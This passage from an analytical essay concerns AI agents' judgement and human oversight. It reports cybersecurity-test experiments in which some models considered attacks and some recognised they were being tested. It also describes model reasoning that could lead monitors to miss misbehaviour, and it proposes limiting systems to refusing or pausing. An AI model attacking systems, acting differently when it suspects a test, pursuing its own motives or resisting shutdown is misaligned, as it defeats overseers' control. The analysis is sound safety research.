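The two zeros have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same habits might attack. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside its task, as a system able to question its conduct should.

Even that result is uncertain. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the scenarios were testing its behaviour in only 2 percent of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The newer models may have better judgement, or they may be better at spotting a test. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. All these experiments involved cybersecurity exercises, and models may be more or less cautious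 in other work.

A system that can discuss its goals can also weaken human oversight, because bad reasoning can give its overseers a plausible reason to leave it running. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. Knight's router, by contrast, produced no justification for its 4 million trades.

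Sometimes the people instructing a system give it a false belief. According to Anthropic, in incidents during its cybersecurity tests, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. To avoid harm from this ordinary error, the model would have had to notice that its instructions were wrong.

### Letting a system stop but not choose

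In simulations from the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for failures in models from six developers. It divided the failures broadly into harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which it pursues motives of its own. Developers have to avoid both, but a remedy for one could worsen the other. A model that obeys more readily will repeat more of its users' mistakes, and one that trusts its own judgement more may resist a user who is right.

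One compromise is to let a system act on its own judgement about its goal only by refusing, pausing or asking a person. It could not replace the goal with another or prevent people from switching it off. If its judgement were wrong, the usual result would be a delay.

This could make human review much more practical. The hypothetical program with 500 sites makes 500,000 decisions an hour, of which 2,500 are wrong. If it flagged 80 percent of the wrong decisions and 1 percent of the right ones, people would have to review about 7,000 decisions an hour. At one minute each, that would take fewer than 120 reviewers working at once, compared with more than 8,300 to check everything. Reviewers should also miss fewer of the errors in front of them, because more than a quarter of the flagged decisions would be wrong, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. About 500 wrong decisions an hour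 would still go unflagged.

The 80 percent is a generous assumption. A program can flag a mistake only if something gives it reason for doubt, and the Mythos 5 experiments suggest that having a task to finish can suppress doubt even when there is evidence for it. Since the model often answered correctly when asked separately, developers could put the question to another copy that has no task to finish, and let its answer block the action. This resembles the guardrail role proposed for Scientist AI. But the second copy would need the relevant facts, and it might share the first one's faults. Every model the researchers questioned about the maintainer gave some invalid arguments.

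Stopping can also do harm. A program that wrongly paused every benefit payment would leave people without money, and if all its copies shared the fault, they would all pause at once. Designers would have to decide in advance how the program can pause safely in each use, as Boeing and the FAA did when they checked that the 737 MAX could fly safely without MCAS.

Somebody also has to answer the system's questions. If the Robodebt program had paused each doubtful debt for review, the reviewer would have been a department that was counting on the savings.
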